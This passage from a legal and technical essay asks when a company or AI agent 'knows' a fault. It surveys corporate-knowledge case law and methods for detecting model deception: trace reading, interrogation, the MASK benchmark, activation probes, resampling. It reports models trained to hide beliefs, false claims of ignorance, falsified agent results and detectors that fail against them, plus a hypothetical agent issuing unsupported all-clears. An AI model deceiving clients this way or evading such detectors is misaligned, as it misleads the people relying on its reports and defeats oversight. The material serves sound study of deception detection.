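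The same reasoning would make the reader's knowledge count under a rule that requires companies to tell clients promptly about faults. It gives much weaker support for calling the company a liar, because a rule against lying has a different purpose.

### Adding up what employees know

In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), the bank had to file a report whenever a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash in a single transaction. One customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts. It reasoned that because companies divide work among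 their employees, a company's knowledge has to include all the parts.

The objection to combining agents' knowledge is that it can create a guilty mind that nobody had. Suppose one agent sees error code 41 but does not know what it means, while another has read in a manual that code 41 means a security fault but has not seen the code appear. Neither suspects a fault. Combining their knowledge means the group "knows" about the fault, although no agent in it has drawn that conclusion. It would be more accurate to say that the company had constructive knowledge of the fault, because it should have put the two facts together.

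The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia raised a similar objection in 2010, in a False Claims Act case against the contractor SAIC. It refused to let jurors establish the required state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge. But it accepted that a company might be acting in deliberate ignorance if its structure kept it from learning that its claims were false.

The Bank of New England jury also had to find that the bank had acted willfully, either through an employee or through flagrant indifference to its duties, so the employees' combined knowledge alone was not enough to convict. The table applies these rules to two versions of the scan, treating the AI agents as employees.

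| Rule | A misnamed field hides the fault from the writer | The company cuts the link to keep reports clean |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Company knows | Company knows |
| Deceit under Armstrong | No deceit | Deceit, if the company meant clients to receive false all-clears |
| Directing mind | Company does not know | Depends on what senior managers knew or avoided learning |
| Collective knowledge | Company knows | Company knows |
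| False Claims Act, as applied to SAIC | Probably not enough | Possibly deliberate ignorance |

### Knowledge held in a company's systems

All these rules begin with what people know. Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, argued in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that companies will escape liability as they move decisions from employees to algorithms. He proposed that courts sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and intending the decisions of its automated systems.

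His argument draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who imagined a man named Otto with a failing memory. Otto writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook serves as his memory and so is part of his mind. By analogy, the reader's work file could be part of the company's mind, in which case nobody would have to decide whether the reader itself knows anything.

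The analogy is weaker for records that nobody uses. Otto constantly consults his notebook and trusts it, whereas a company may store millions of logs that no person or program ever opens. If storage were enough, the company would know about the fault even if no agent had read the log, and it would be impossible to distinguish ignorance from knowledge. Another difference, Perrier points out, is that a notebook preserves what its owner wrote, while a language model that searches company records may invent an answer. He would therefore measure a company's knowledge by how easily and reliably it can retrieve a fact.

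### Quoine v. B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when software acts alone. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its program placed most of the market-making orders there, using prices from other exchanges. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which then stopped creating new orders to trade Ethereum for bitcoin. Someone had also disabled the setting that would have triggered an error message.

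As the remaining orders ran out, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ethereum could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price available. The only offers left were from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written its software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin per Ethereum whenever there were too few orders to calculate a normal one. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 Ethereum, roughly 250 times the market rate. The exchange, Quoine, reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

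Quoine argued that its customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 knew it. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party actually knows that the other is mistaken about a fundamental term, and courts treat willful blindness as actual knowledge. A court may also set a contract aside if one party had constructive knowledge of the mistake and acted unconscionably. But the trades took place at night, and nobody at B2C2 knew about them until morning.

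Four of the five judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's software was deterministic: it always gave the same output for the same input and did only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The judges therefore asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a mistake. The majority counted anything he learned up to the time of the trades. If he had discovered the problem at Quoine and left his software running to profit from it, that knowledge would have counted against B2C2.

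Boonen had not done so. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. To know of the mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract but lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it.

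Lord Mance dissented. B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", so it had recognised the mistake as soon as a person saw the trades. Mance thought the majority's test left out the market conditions that normally show whether a price is a mistake. To meet it, Boonen would have had to predict this particular failure, or believe in advance that every trade at his price must be an error. Mance would instead have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and let Quoine reverse the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. The majority considered his approach artificial, because both sides had chosen a way of trading that gave nobody a chance to check the terms before a trade.

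Mance's test is a poor test of deception, though it is attractive for deciding whether to undo a transaction. Anyone who had read the log would have known that the all-clear was false, so an honestly mistaken agent would fail the test along with one that suspected a fault. Mance mainly objected that B2C2 insisted on enforcing the trades after it understood what had happened. The equivalent for an AI report would be a duty to correct it once someone discovers the fault.

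### When nobody wrote the behaviour

The majority described deterministic software as following written rules and producing repeatable output. Engineers can set up a language model to give much the same answer every time, but that answer still doesn't come from a rule somebody wrote. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the Singapore doctrine, defines deterministic algorithms partly by their pre-programmed rules. When attributing knowledge, the absence of a written rule matters more than whether the output is repeatable. If an agent has learned to leave suspicious logs closed, for example, that habit came from training, and its developer may never have thought about logs.

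The trial judge in Quoine left this question open. He expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Part of the majority's rule could still apply. The rule required knowledge of the type of mistake but not its details, and it covered people who run a program as well as those who write it. Suppose a developer's tests show that an agent doesn't open the log in 15 of 100 scans and declares all 15 clean. If the developer sells the service anyway and advertises complete reports, it knows what type of false report its clients will receive, although it cannot know which reports will be false. If the developer never ran such tests, it has no actual knowledge, and the question is whether a reasonable developer would have run them.

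Warnings also matter in American criminal law. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* observes that AI's unpredictability arguably shields developers from crimes that require knowledge, but it also discusses People v. Knoller, a California case about two dogs that killed a neighbour. Nobody had planned the attack, but the owner had received repeated warnings, and the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents. The California Supreme Court held that the murder charge required awareness that her conduct endangered life, not knowledge that death was highly probable.

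Warnings to a company are not always enough to convict it. Just Security recounts that Indiana prosecutors argued Ford's executives had known about a dangerous flaw in the Pinto's fuel tank, but a jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide.

A developer's knowledge also doesn't establish what the agent suspected. The developer in the example knows that about 15% of scans end in an unsupported all-clear. The agent handling one of those scans may have suspected a fault, or it may not have registered the words "see log". The developer could be deceiving its clients about the service in either case, but the agent could be willfully blind only if it suspected a fault.

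### Who acts when an agent acts

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had obtained against the AI company Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against unauthorised access to computers. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity, so Amazon was unlikely to win.

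Stockopedia reports that one judge asked during the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court did not need to answer that question. EFF, a digital rights group that submitted a brief in the case, quotes the court's conclusion that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court also noted that almost no case law addressed responsibility for AI agents.

The Ninth Circuit's decision is narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) stresses that it depends on the facts before the court, including that the requests came from the user's own browser. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) adds that the court created no new regime for AI agents and left tort claims open. On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw.

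The court attributed an act to the user, which is different from attributing knowledge. A user who tells the assistant to buy the cheapest kettle doesn't know what it reads along the way. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges were concerned that users could face criminal liability for using agents. If a crime requires knowledge and the user is the one who acts, presumably only the user's own knowledge would count. If only the assistant had read a warning, the law might then treat nobody as having known about it.

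Treating the agent as the user's tool makes even less sense when the agent misleads that user. If the client runs the scan agent on her own computer, the same reasoning would imply that she sent the false all-clear to herself.

### Whose statement is it?

A Munich court took a different approach to AI statements in LG München I (2026), decided on May 28. Two publishing companies had sued Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. When someone searched for one publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview answered "Yes". It then linked the publishers to subscription traps and to companies they had no connection with. None of the pages it cited made that link, and the first one listed, a law firm's article, was not about the publishers.

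The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements because they presented new claims in their own words and order, rather than simply listing other people's pages. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. This made Google a direct "interferer" under German law, so the publishers could obtain an order to stop the statements without proving fault. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the links. It also found that Google could have compared the overviews with the pages they cited, but had not done so even after the publishers complained.

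The court weighed Google's right to free expression against the publishers' rights. Although the overview was Google's statement, the court gave Google's interest less weight because the opinion in the overview came mainly from an algorithm and did not express any person's conviction.

That is a coherent basis for an injunction, but it does not automatically extend to fraud. Under Derry v. Peek, a false statement made without belief in its truth is fraudulent. If the lack of a human conviction proved a lack of belief, every false overview would defraud anyone whom Google meant to rely on it and who lost money by doing so. But Lord Herschell was concerned with speakers who were aware that they did not know whether their statements were true. The Munich court did not find that Google had this awareness, and did not need to.

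The argument that Google had knowledge is stronger for the period after February 2, 2026, when the publishers complained. A similar overview was still appearing on February 10, by which time Google had received a specific warning and could check it. Google had replied to the publishers' email that it could not process complaints sent to that address. They complained again through its online form, and on February 24 it asked for more information. In court, Google argued that neither complaint had made any violation obvious. Whether Google's response was avoidance or ordinary delay would depend on who read the complaints and what they did next.

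The ruling is interim, and So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, reported in June that Google planned to appeal. But Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, identifies similar decisions by courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm under different branches of German law. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

### Judging an agent as if it had a mind

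In July 2025, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, published *AI and the Law*, a discussion paper that raises a problem with the many legal wrongs that require knowledge, intention or dishonesty. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. If no person or company has the required state of mind, there may be nobody to hold liable. The paper makes no proposals for reform, but it discusses giving some AI systems legal personality as one radical option.

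In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a more limited change. They argue that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights or treating them as persons, and that developers should design agents to obey those duties. Some duties depend on mental states, so they ask whether an agent can be judged as if it had such states. They think this need not wait for philosophers to agree on whether AI systems have minds. Courts already infer what a person knew from what that person saw, said and did, and similar evidence is available for an agent.

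In the divided scan, this approach would treat the reading agent as knowing about the fault, because it recorded the fault in its work file. It would treat the writing agent as not knowing, because nothing in that agent's context mentioned a fault. The approach judges agents as if they had minds, but it does not establish whether two agents share a mind, so a court would still need something like the rules for companies to combine what the two agents know.

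That difficulty disappears if the writer suspected a fault and could have asked the reader about it, but did not because it would have had to report a bad answer. The writer itself would then be willfully blind, at least under the tests that do not require an outward act of avoidance, and nobody would have to add the reader's knowledge to the writer's.

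## Testing whether the model suspected the truth

Every version of the scan example so far has specified the agent's credence. A real assessor has only a transcript, perhaps a reasoning trace, and sometimes access to the model. Willful blindness requires suspicion, so the assessor must infer from this material whether the agent thought a fault was likely.

### What would count as belief in a model

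Suspicion is a degree of belief, so the assessor first needs a criterion for belief in a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for one in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They propose four conditions for a pattern of activations to count as belief-like:

1. **Accuracy.** The pattern marks claims correctly on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
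2. **Coherence.** It roughly obeys logic and probability, and stays the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
3. **Uniformity.** Researchers can read it in the same way across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
4. **Use.** The model relies on it to produce its output.

A pattern can meet each condition to varying degrees, and no condition is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined a method that selected only for accuracy, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but none containing "not". When they added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is not enough either, because a pattern that tracked what most Westerners believe would also be coherent.

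In one hypothetical example, a model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. Researchers alter its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then picks the newspaper, it was probably relying on that pattern of activations to choose.

Thormann sets a weaker standard than Herrmann and Levinstein. He defines a generalised belief, or g-belief, as a state that combines with a desire-like state to cause behaviour that would tend to satisfy the desire if the belief were true. The two states must be able to vary separately and produce different behaviour, and they must exist because they played this role in the system's design or training. A thermostat qualifies because it compares the temperature it measures with the one someone has set. G-beliefs must meet the condition of use, but they need not be uniform and can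 be less accurate and coherent. The scan agent would g-believe that there was a fault if it was in a state that would lead it to warn a client when its goal was to inform them, and to reassure the client when its goal was to mislead them.

Interpretationists hold that an agent believes whatever best explains and predicts its behaviour, given what it wants. They do not require any particular internal state. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt a version of this view, but warn that it is harder to apply to models than to animals. If we know that a dog is hungry, we can infer from its behaviour where it thinks the food is. We know much less about what a model wants. An agent that does not open a log might suspect a fault and want to avoid reporting it, or it might suspect nothing and want to finish its task.

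One of the two main objections to ascribing beliefs to models is that their apparent beliefs are unstable. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they suspect that the first instruction changed what the model believed about itself.

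The other objection is that the beliefs may belong to a character the model is playing. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to act as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. It assured him that everything was secure, but also wrote stage directions for itself, such as "I snap to attention". These suggest that the model may have been writing a character who lies, as a novelist might, rather than lying itself.

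These objections do not rule out testing for belief, but they mean that a belief found in one context may be absent in another. The relevant belief is the one the agent held when it wrote the report.

### Evidence, recognition and suspicion

Assessors can easily mistake two other findings for suspicion.

| Finding | In the scan |
|---|---|
| The evidence was in the model's input | The words "see log" were in the agent's context |
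| The model could recognise what the evidence meant | If someone asks, the agent answers that "see log" probably indicates a fault |
| The model represented the fault while acting | As the agent wrote the all-clear, its internal state reflected a substantial chance of a fault |

An agent suspects a likely fault only if it represents that fault while acting. Having "see log" in its context is not enough, just as having an unread letter on a desk is not enough to suspect what it contains. An agent that could recognise what the words mean but never considered them has at most constructive knowledge. It resembles Simons's distracted driver, who would admit the danger if asked.

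Asking a model about a fact can make it consider the fact for the first time, so its answer may not show what it suspected earlier. Smith and colleagues raise this problem about role-play, where a model that drops its character when asked may not have regarded the scene as fictional until then. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a false statement as a lie only if the model knows it is lying in the context where it lies. They note that some earlier researchers accepted a contrary belief in any context. Willful blindness requires the stricter standard, because courts ask what the defendant suspected at the time.

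### Reading the reasoning trace

The simplest test is to read what the model wrote while it worked. If the scan agent's trace includes "see log probably means it found something", that is direct evidence that the agent suspected the truth at the time. The evidence is weaker if the agent was only listing possibilities or later rejected the idea.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested a version of this method on 13 models they had trained to hide something. One type of model assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. GPT-5.5 Pro read each transcript and rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the tested model had lied. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, was 0.82. Guessing would score 0.5.

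That figure probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers verified the hidden beliefs mainly by reading the traces, and removed any response whose trace showed no clear sign of the belief. This made the remaining lies easier to catch for a judge that reads traces.

If a trace doesn't mention a suspicion, that proves much less. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a question. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but their traces mentioned relying on the hint in only 20–30% of cases. An agent could similarly react to "see log" without writing anything about it. Suspecting something about two words doesn't require many written steps, although planning a complicated deception might.

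### Asking follow-up questions

An assessor can also ask the agent what it suspected, but the answer may depend on the wording of the question. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had trained to hide a goal. It answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?" and no to "Do you have a secret objective?" In another test, it falsely confessed to four bad habits, such as inventing citations, in 17.5–20% of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of theirs.

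Leading questions are a particular danger. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Asking a model "Did you suspect that the log recorded a fault?" might likewise prompt the answer the assessor hopes for. "What did you expect the log to contain?" is safer, and an assessor should ask it before any question that mentions faults.

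The assessor also needs a control group of agents whose summary read "scan complete". If they claim to have suspected a fault just as often, the confessions are not evidence that an agent suspected anything. Denials are weak evidence too, because an agent that hid its suspicion may keep hiding it. Even a sincere answer may be an explanation the agent has just worked out from the transcript.

### Showing the evidence to a fresh copy

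A fresh copy of the model has no memory of the task, so it has no earlier report to defend. The assessor can show it one piece of evidence at a time and ask how it interprets each. If 85 of 100 fresh copies interpret a summary reading "see log" as a sign of a fault, but only 10 of 100 interpret "scan complete" that way, the model clearly recognises what the words mean.

That does not establish that the original agent noticed the two words, because the question draws the copy's attention to them, while the agent may have met them among thousands of others. Showing the copy the whole transcript and asking an open question reduces this problem. Smith and colleagues took similar precautions when they checked whether models found the prompts in a well-known honesty test realistic. They compared the prompts with ones from real users and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro a less leading question, what job whoever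 wrote each prompt probably had. For the test prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer.

The honesty test was MASK, which relies on a similar comparison between contexts. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote over 1,500 examples, each about a checkable claim such as the US poverty rate in 2020. In most of them, the procedure has three steps:

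1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state something false.
2. In separate, neutral prompts, the researchers ask about the same claim three times. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
3. Another model extracts the position taken in each answer, and a program counts a lie if the statement under pressure contradicts the belief.

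The researchers tested 30 models that were current in early 2025. Among the ten they highlighted, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest. The automated labels agreed with manual ones in 86.4% of the 150 cases checked. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether it had lied, its answers agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time.

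MASK is good at separating lies from mistakes about well-known facts, but it would be a poor test of the scan agent. It looks for settled beliefs, so a model that wavers because its credence is 0.7 might count as having no belief. In one of MASK's six categories, the prompt supplies the relevant facts, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that MASK therefore does not ask about the model's beliefs in that category. This treats evidence in the input as belief, which is reasonable if the prompt states plainly that a breach occurred, but not if it only contains the words "see log".

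### Reading activations with probes

An activation probe could in principle detect a suspicion that the agent never expressed. Probes are usually linear, meaning that they multiply each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and add the results to get a score.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known deception probe in 2025. According to Cooney and colleagues, who re-implemented it, its training data paired simple factual statements with instructions to be either honest or deceptive. The probe learned to distinguish the model's activations under the two kinds of instruction. It scores a new answer by averaging the scores of the answer's tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would flag about 1% of ordinary, harmless answers.

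*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for the original results. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance. The 2025 paper also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold using individual tokens rather than each answer's average. After they corrected this, detection on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

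The probe did much worse on the 13 models trained to hide something. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.85 when researchers told ordinary versions of those models to lie, but 0.52 on the trained ones. Cooney and colleagues also tested a new probe, applied at the model's answer to "did you lie?", which fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested false claims of ignorance, in which a model says it does not know the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. A standard probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning that it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe at a deeper layer ranked the answers well but detected none of the lies at the usual threshold.

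An honest denial and a dishonest one can use exactly the same words, and Al Zami and colleagues found that several of their detectors were mainly responding to wording. To control for this, they took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, inserted the same "I do not know" after each, and measured how the model's activations differed between the two sets. The resulting detector separated lies from identical honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on a fourth. Across the whole benchmark, none of their six detectors caught as many as half of the lies on any model when false alarms were limited to 1% of honest answers.

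There is also evidence that probes generalise. *Rift* (2026) reports that a detector built on Qwen also worked on the Phi-3 and SmolLM2 model families, and that the signal carried over between languages. The researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length as the lie prompts, in case the detector was only measuring length. These results suggest that models represent prompted lies in similar ways, but Cooney and colleagues' results show that detectors that work on prompted lies may not work on lies that come from training.

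A high probe score can also reflect something other than suspicion. Jayabahu trained a model to report a secret 0 or 1 truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He fitted a probe for the true value using only the honest conversations, where the true value always matched the answer the model was supposed to give, so the probe could have learned either. In the rival conversations the two were always opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must sum to 1. It scored 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the truth.

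The secret value was therefore still present in the model's activations, but Jayabahu does not claim that the model believed or used it. The prompt stated the value, and the better probe may have read only a copy carried forward from there. Likewise, a probe that found "see log" in the scan agent's activations would show only that the words had reached the model.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified results in the work of Gemini agents. The researchers fed Gemini's transcripts to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The result is useful for finding suspicious transcripts, but it shows what GLM-4.7-Flash could recognise in them, not what Gemini represented at the time.

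Even a reliable deception probe could mislead an assessor about whether the agent suspected a fault. The agent knows that it never opened the log, so its flat statement that the scan found no faults could trigger the probe even if the agent didn't suspect one. To test for suspicion, researchers would need a probe that measures how likely the agent thinks a fault is, trained on scans with varying evidence of faults.

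### Resampling with edited evidence

Resampling tests whether the evidence affected what the agent did. The assessor goes back to the moment the scan finished, changes part of the evidence, and runs the agent many times from there. Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, in which researchers change a model's situation slightly and measure how its actions change.

The most useful actions for testing suspicion depend on the suspected fact but are not statements about it. Suppose the agent must book a maintenance slot before it writes its report. It books a long slot in 60 of 100 runs when the summary reads "see log", and in 15 of 100 when the summary reads "scan complete". The phrase "see log" apparently made it expect more repairs. If it then tells the client there are no faults, its booking contradicts its report.

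Cooney and colleagues used a similar indirect test on their own models. They asked the model that denied knowing the user's gender to translate into French a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery, and it chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the hidden belief in 78% of such unfamiliar tasks.

A change in behaviour might still be a reflex. An agent may have learned to book long slots whenever it meets the words "see log", much as an opossum plays dead without considering what the predator will think. To check, the assessor can reword the evidence, for example as "further details in file", and separately add a note that this scanner writes "see log" after every scan. An agent that suspected a fault should still react to the reworded evidence, and its suspicion should weaken after the note.

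Resampling also describes the model's tendencies better than it describes one past event. If the agent books a long slot in 60 of 100 runs, the original run may have been more like the other 40. Restarting from a later point, with the agent's original reasoning still in its context, more closely reproduces what happened but makes the evidence less likely to affect the result.

### When nobody can check the answer

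All these tests face the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it represents when nobody can check the answer. The problem affects the scan too. Anyone can open the log and see whether there was a fault, but no record independently shows whether the agent suspected one.

Suppose developers train a system to read an agent's activations and report what the agent thinks. They grade it on 1,000 scans that people have checked thoroughly. The system might learn to report what the agent represents, or to predict what a human inspector would conclude. If the inspectors and the agent agreed on all 1,000 scans, both methods would earn perfect grades. The two methods would give different answers only when the agent had noticed something the inspectors missed, and those are the cases the developers wanted the system for.

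Herrmann and Levinstein describe the same difficulty for any method that relies on accuracy. Researchers can train and test it only on settled facts, and on those facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Coherence can help a little, because researchers can test it without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model's probabilities for even and odd should add up to 1. But a prediction of what inspectors would conclude could be just as coherent.

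Jayabahu's better probe worked because he had labelled examples in which the truth and the prescribed answer differed. Such examples are hard to obtain for a real agent. Cooney and colleagues point out that the task is circular, since researchers can confirm that a model is lying only if they can already detect what it believes. Researchers therefore tend to test their detectors on lies that are easier to detect.

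### Turning mixed results into a credence

An assessor will usually have some results that point towards suspicion and others that point away from it. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine them. For each result, the assessor estimates how likely it would be if the agent had suspected a fault and how likely if it had not, and divides the first figure by the second. Then

odds after testing = odds before testing × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

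Suppose the assessor starts with a credence of 0.3 that the agent suspected a fault, which gives odds of about 0.43 (0.3/0.7). The estimates below are invented for illustration.

| Result | Probability if the agent suspected a fault | Probability if it did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copies recognise what "see log" means | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 |
| The reasoning trace does not mention a fault | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
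| In reruns, "see log" leads to longer maintenance slots | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| A probe does not raise an alarm | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The ratios multiply to about 2.7, which raises the odds to about 1.17 and the credence to 0.54. The fresh copies barely change the result, because many agents that suspected nothing would also recognise the words if asked. The silent probe also has little effect, because it would miss most suspicious agents.

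Published error rates can supply some of these estimates, but only if they fit the case. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 56.8% of deceptive transcripts at a false-alarm rate of 2%, which suggests a ratio of about 28. But the 2% applies to single turns. If one alarm is enough to flag a transcript, and false alarms are independent, an honest transcript of 20 turns has a 33% chance of being flagged, and the ratio would be only about 1.7. At a stricter false-alarm rate of 1% per turn, the probe caught 18.9% of deceptive transcripts.

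Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If the agent was playing a role, its trace and its answers to follow-up questions could both be misleading, so an assessor should not count them as independent evidence. Answers to five rewordings of the same question should count for little more than one answer.

How sure an assessor is that the agent suspected a fault is also different from how sure the agent was that there was one. An assessor might be 54% sure that the agent had some suspicion but only 30% sure that it thought a fault highly probable, as Global-Tech requires. A civil court applying the more-likely-than-not standard could then find that the agent suspected a fault, but not that its suspicion was strong enough for willful blindness.

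Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as a claim that there is at least a 95% probability that it lacks a particular belief. An assessor should therefore be wary of claiming that much confidence based on a probe or an interview. Higher confidence is easier to defend if the agent wrote down its suspicion before the report and then acted on it, for instance by booking the long slot.

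## Measuring what the system could easily have found out

If an assessor cannot show that the scan agent suspected a fault, they may still show that it had constructive knowledge, meaning that a reasonable party in its position would have found the fault. The assessor must then decide who counts as a reasonable party and how much checking to expect of them.

### A careful human professional

Courts usually judge a careless person by what an ordinary, careful person would have done, even if the careless person could not have done better. In Vaughan v. Menlove (1837), a man of below-average intelligence argued that this was unfair to him, and the court disagreed. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) gives two reasons for the rule. Victims suffer just as much when the person who harmed them was doing his best, and a court does not have to work out what he was thinking. The second reason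 is especially attractive for AI because it is so hard to establish what a model believed.

The natural human comparison for the scan agent is a security technician with the same summary and access to the same log. A careful technician who read "see log" would open the log, so the agent falls short of that standard.

This comparison is too lenient for tasks that machines do better. If the fault is on one line of a 40,000-line log, a technician might reasonably read only the last page, but an agent could search the whole file in seconds. The comparison can also be too strict. A technician may remember that the scanner wrote "see log" before every fault last month, while an agent that starts each task with an empty context has no memory of those faults.

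Better tools reduce this leniency. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which discusses Australian law, notes that the standard expected of professionals shifts as their profession adopts a tool. Courts likewise assess company directors by what a reasonable director would have detected with the available information systems. Once technicians routinely search logs with software, a careful technician would search all 40,000 lines.

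### A comparable model

*How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021) proposes a separate "reasonable algorithm" standard that allows for differences between human and algorithmic decisions. Abbott, who writes about accidents, especially those involving self-driving cars, would introduce a similar standard in stages. He would first compare computers with a reasonable person. Once computers are safer than people and practical to use in their place, he would judge people and computers alike by what a computer would have done.

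In his example, a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car going 40 miles per hour, and the driver hits the child. If the same car under automated control would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver is liable, however quickly she reacted. A court could likewise judge a self-driving Audi by the stopping distances of self-driving Volvos.

Abbott notes that the benchmark could be the customary, average or safest technology, and this choice could decide the outcome for the scan. Suppose ten scan agents are on sale, and seven of them don't open the log after reading "see log". By the customary standard, an agent that does the same has done nothing wrong. This is too lenient if developers train their models in similar ways and give them all the same flaw. But the safest agent may cost far more than most clients can pay, so comparing every agent with it would be too strict.

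Abbott would not hold people to the computer standard if no suitable computer existed at the time, if one was unobtainable or prohibitively expensive, or if there was another overriding reason not to use one. Similar limits make sense when comparing models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, simulated a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This shows that a lower rate is possible, but not that Anthropic could have achieved it when it built Mythos 5.

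The comparison should also fit the situation. Abbott imagines a self-driving car that is ten times safer than a human driver in general but only half as safe on ice. Under his standard, a driver who crashes on black ice would not be liable if the computer would have crashed too. Similarly, an agent that is better than its rivals at most security work may be worse at reading one scanner's logs, so the only fair benchmark is its rivals' performance on those logs.

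*Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers holding an agent built for a particular field to a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same work. Expecting more from more capable systems in this way might lead developers to avoid building specialised agents, even where those would be more reliable.

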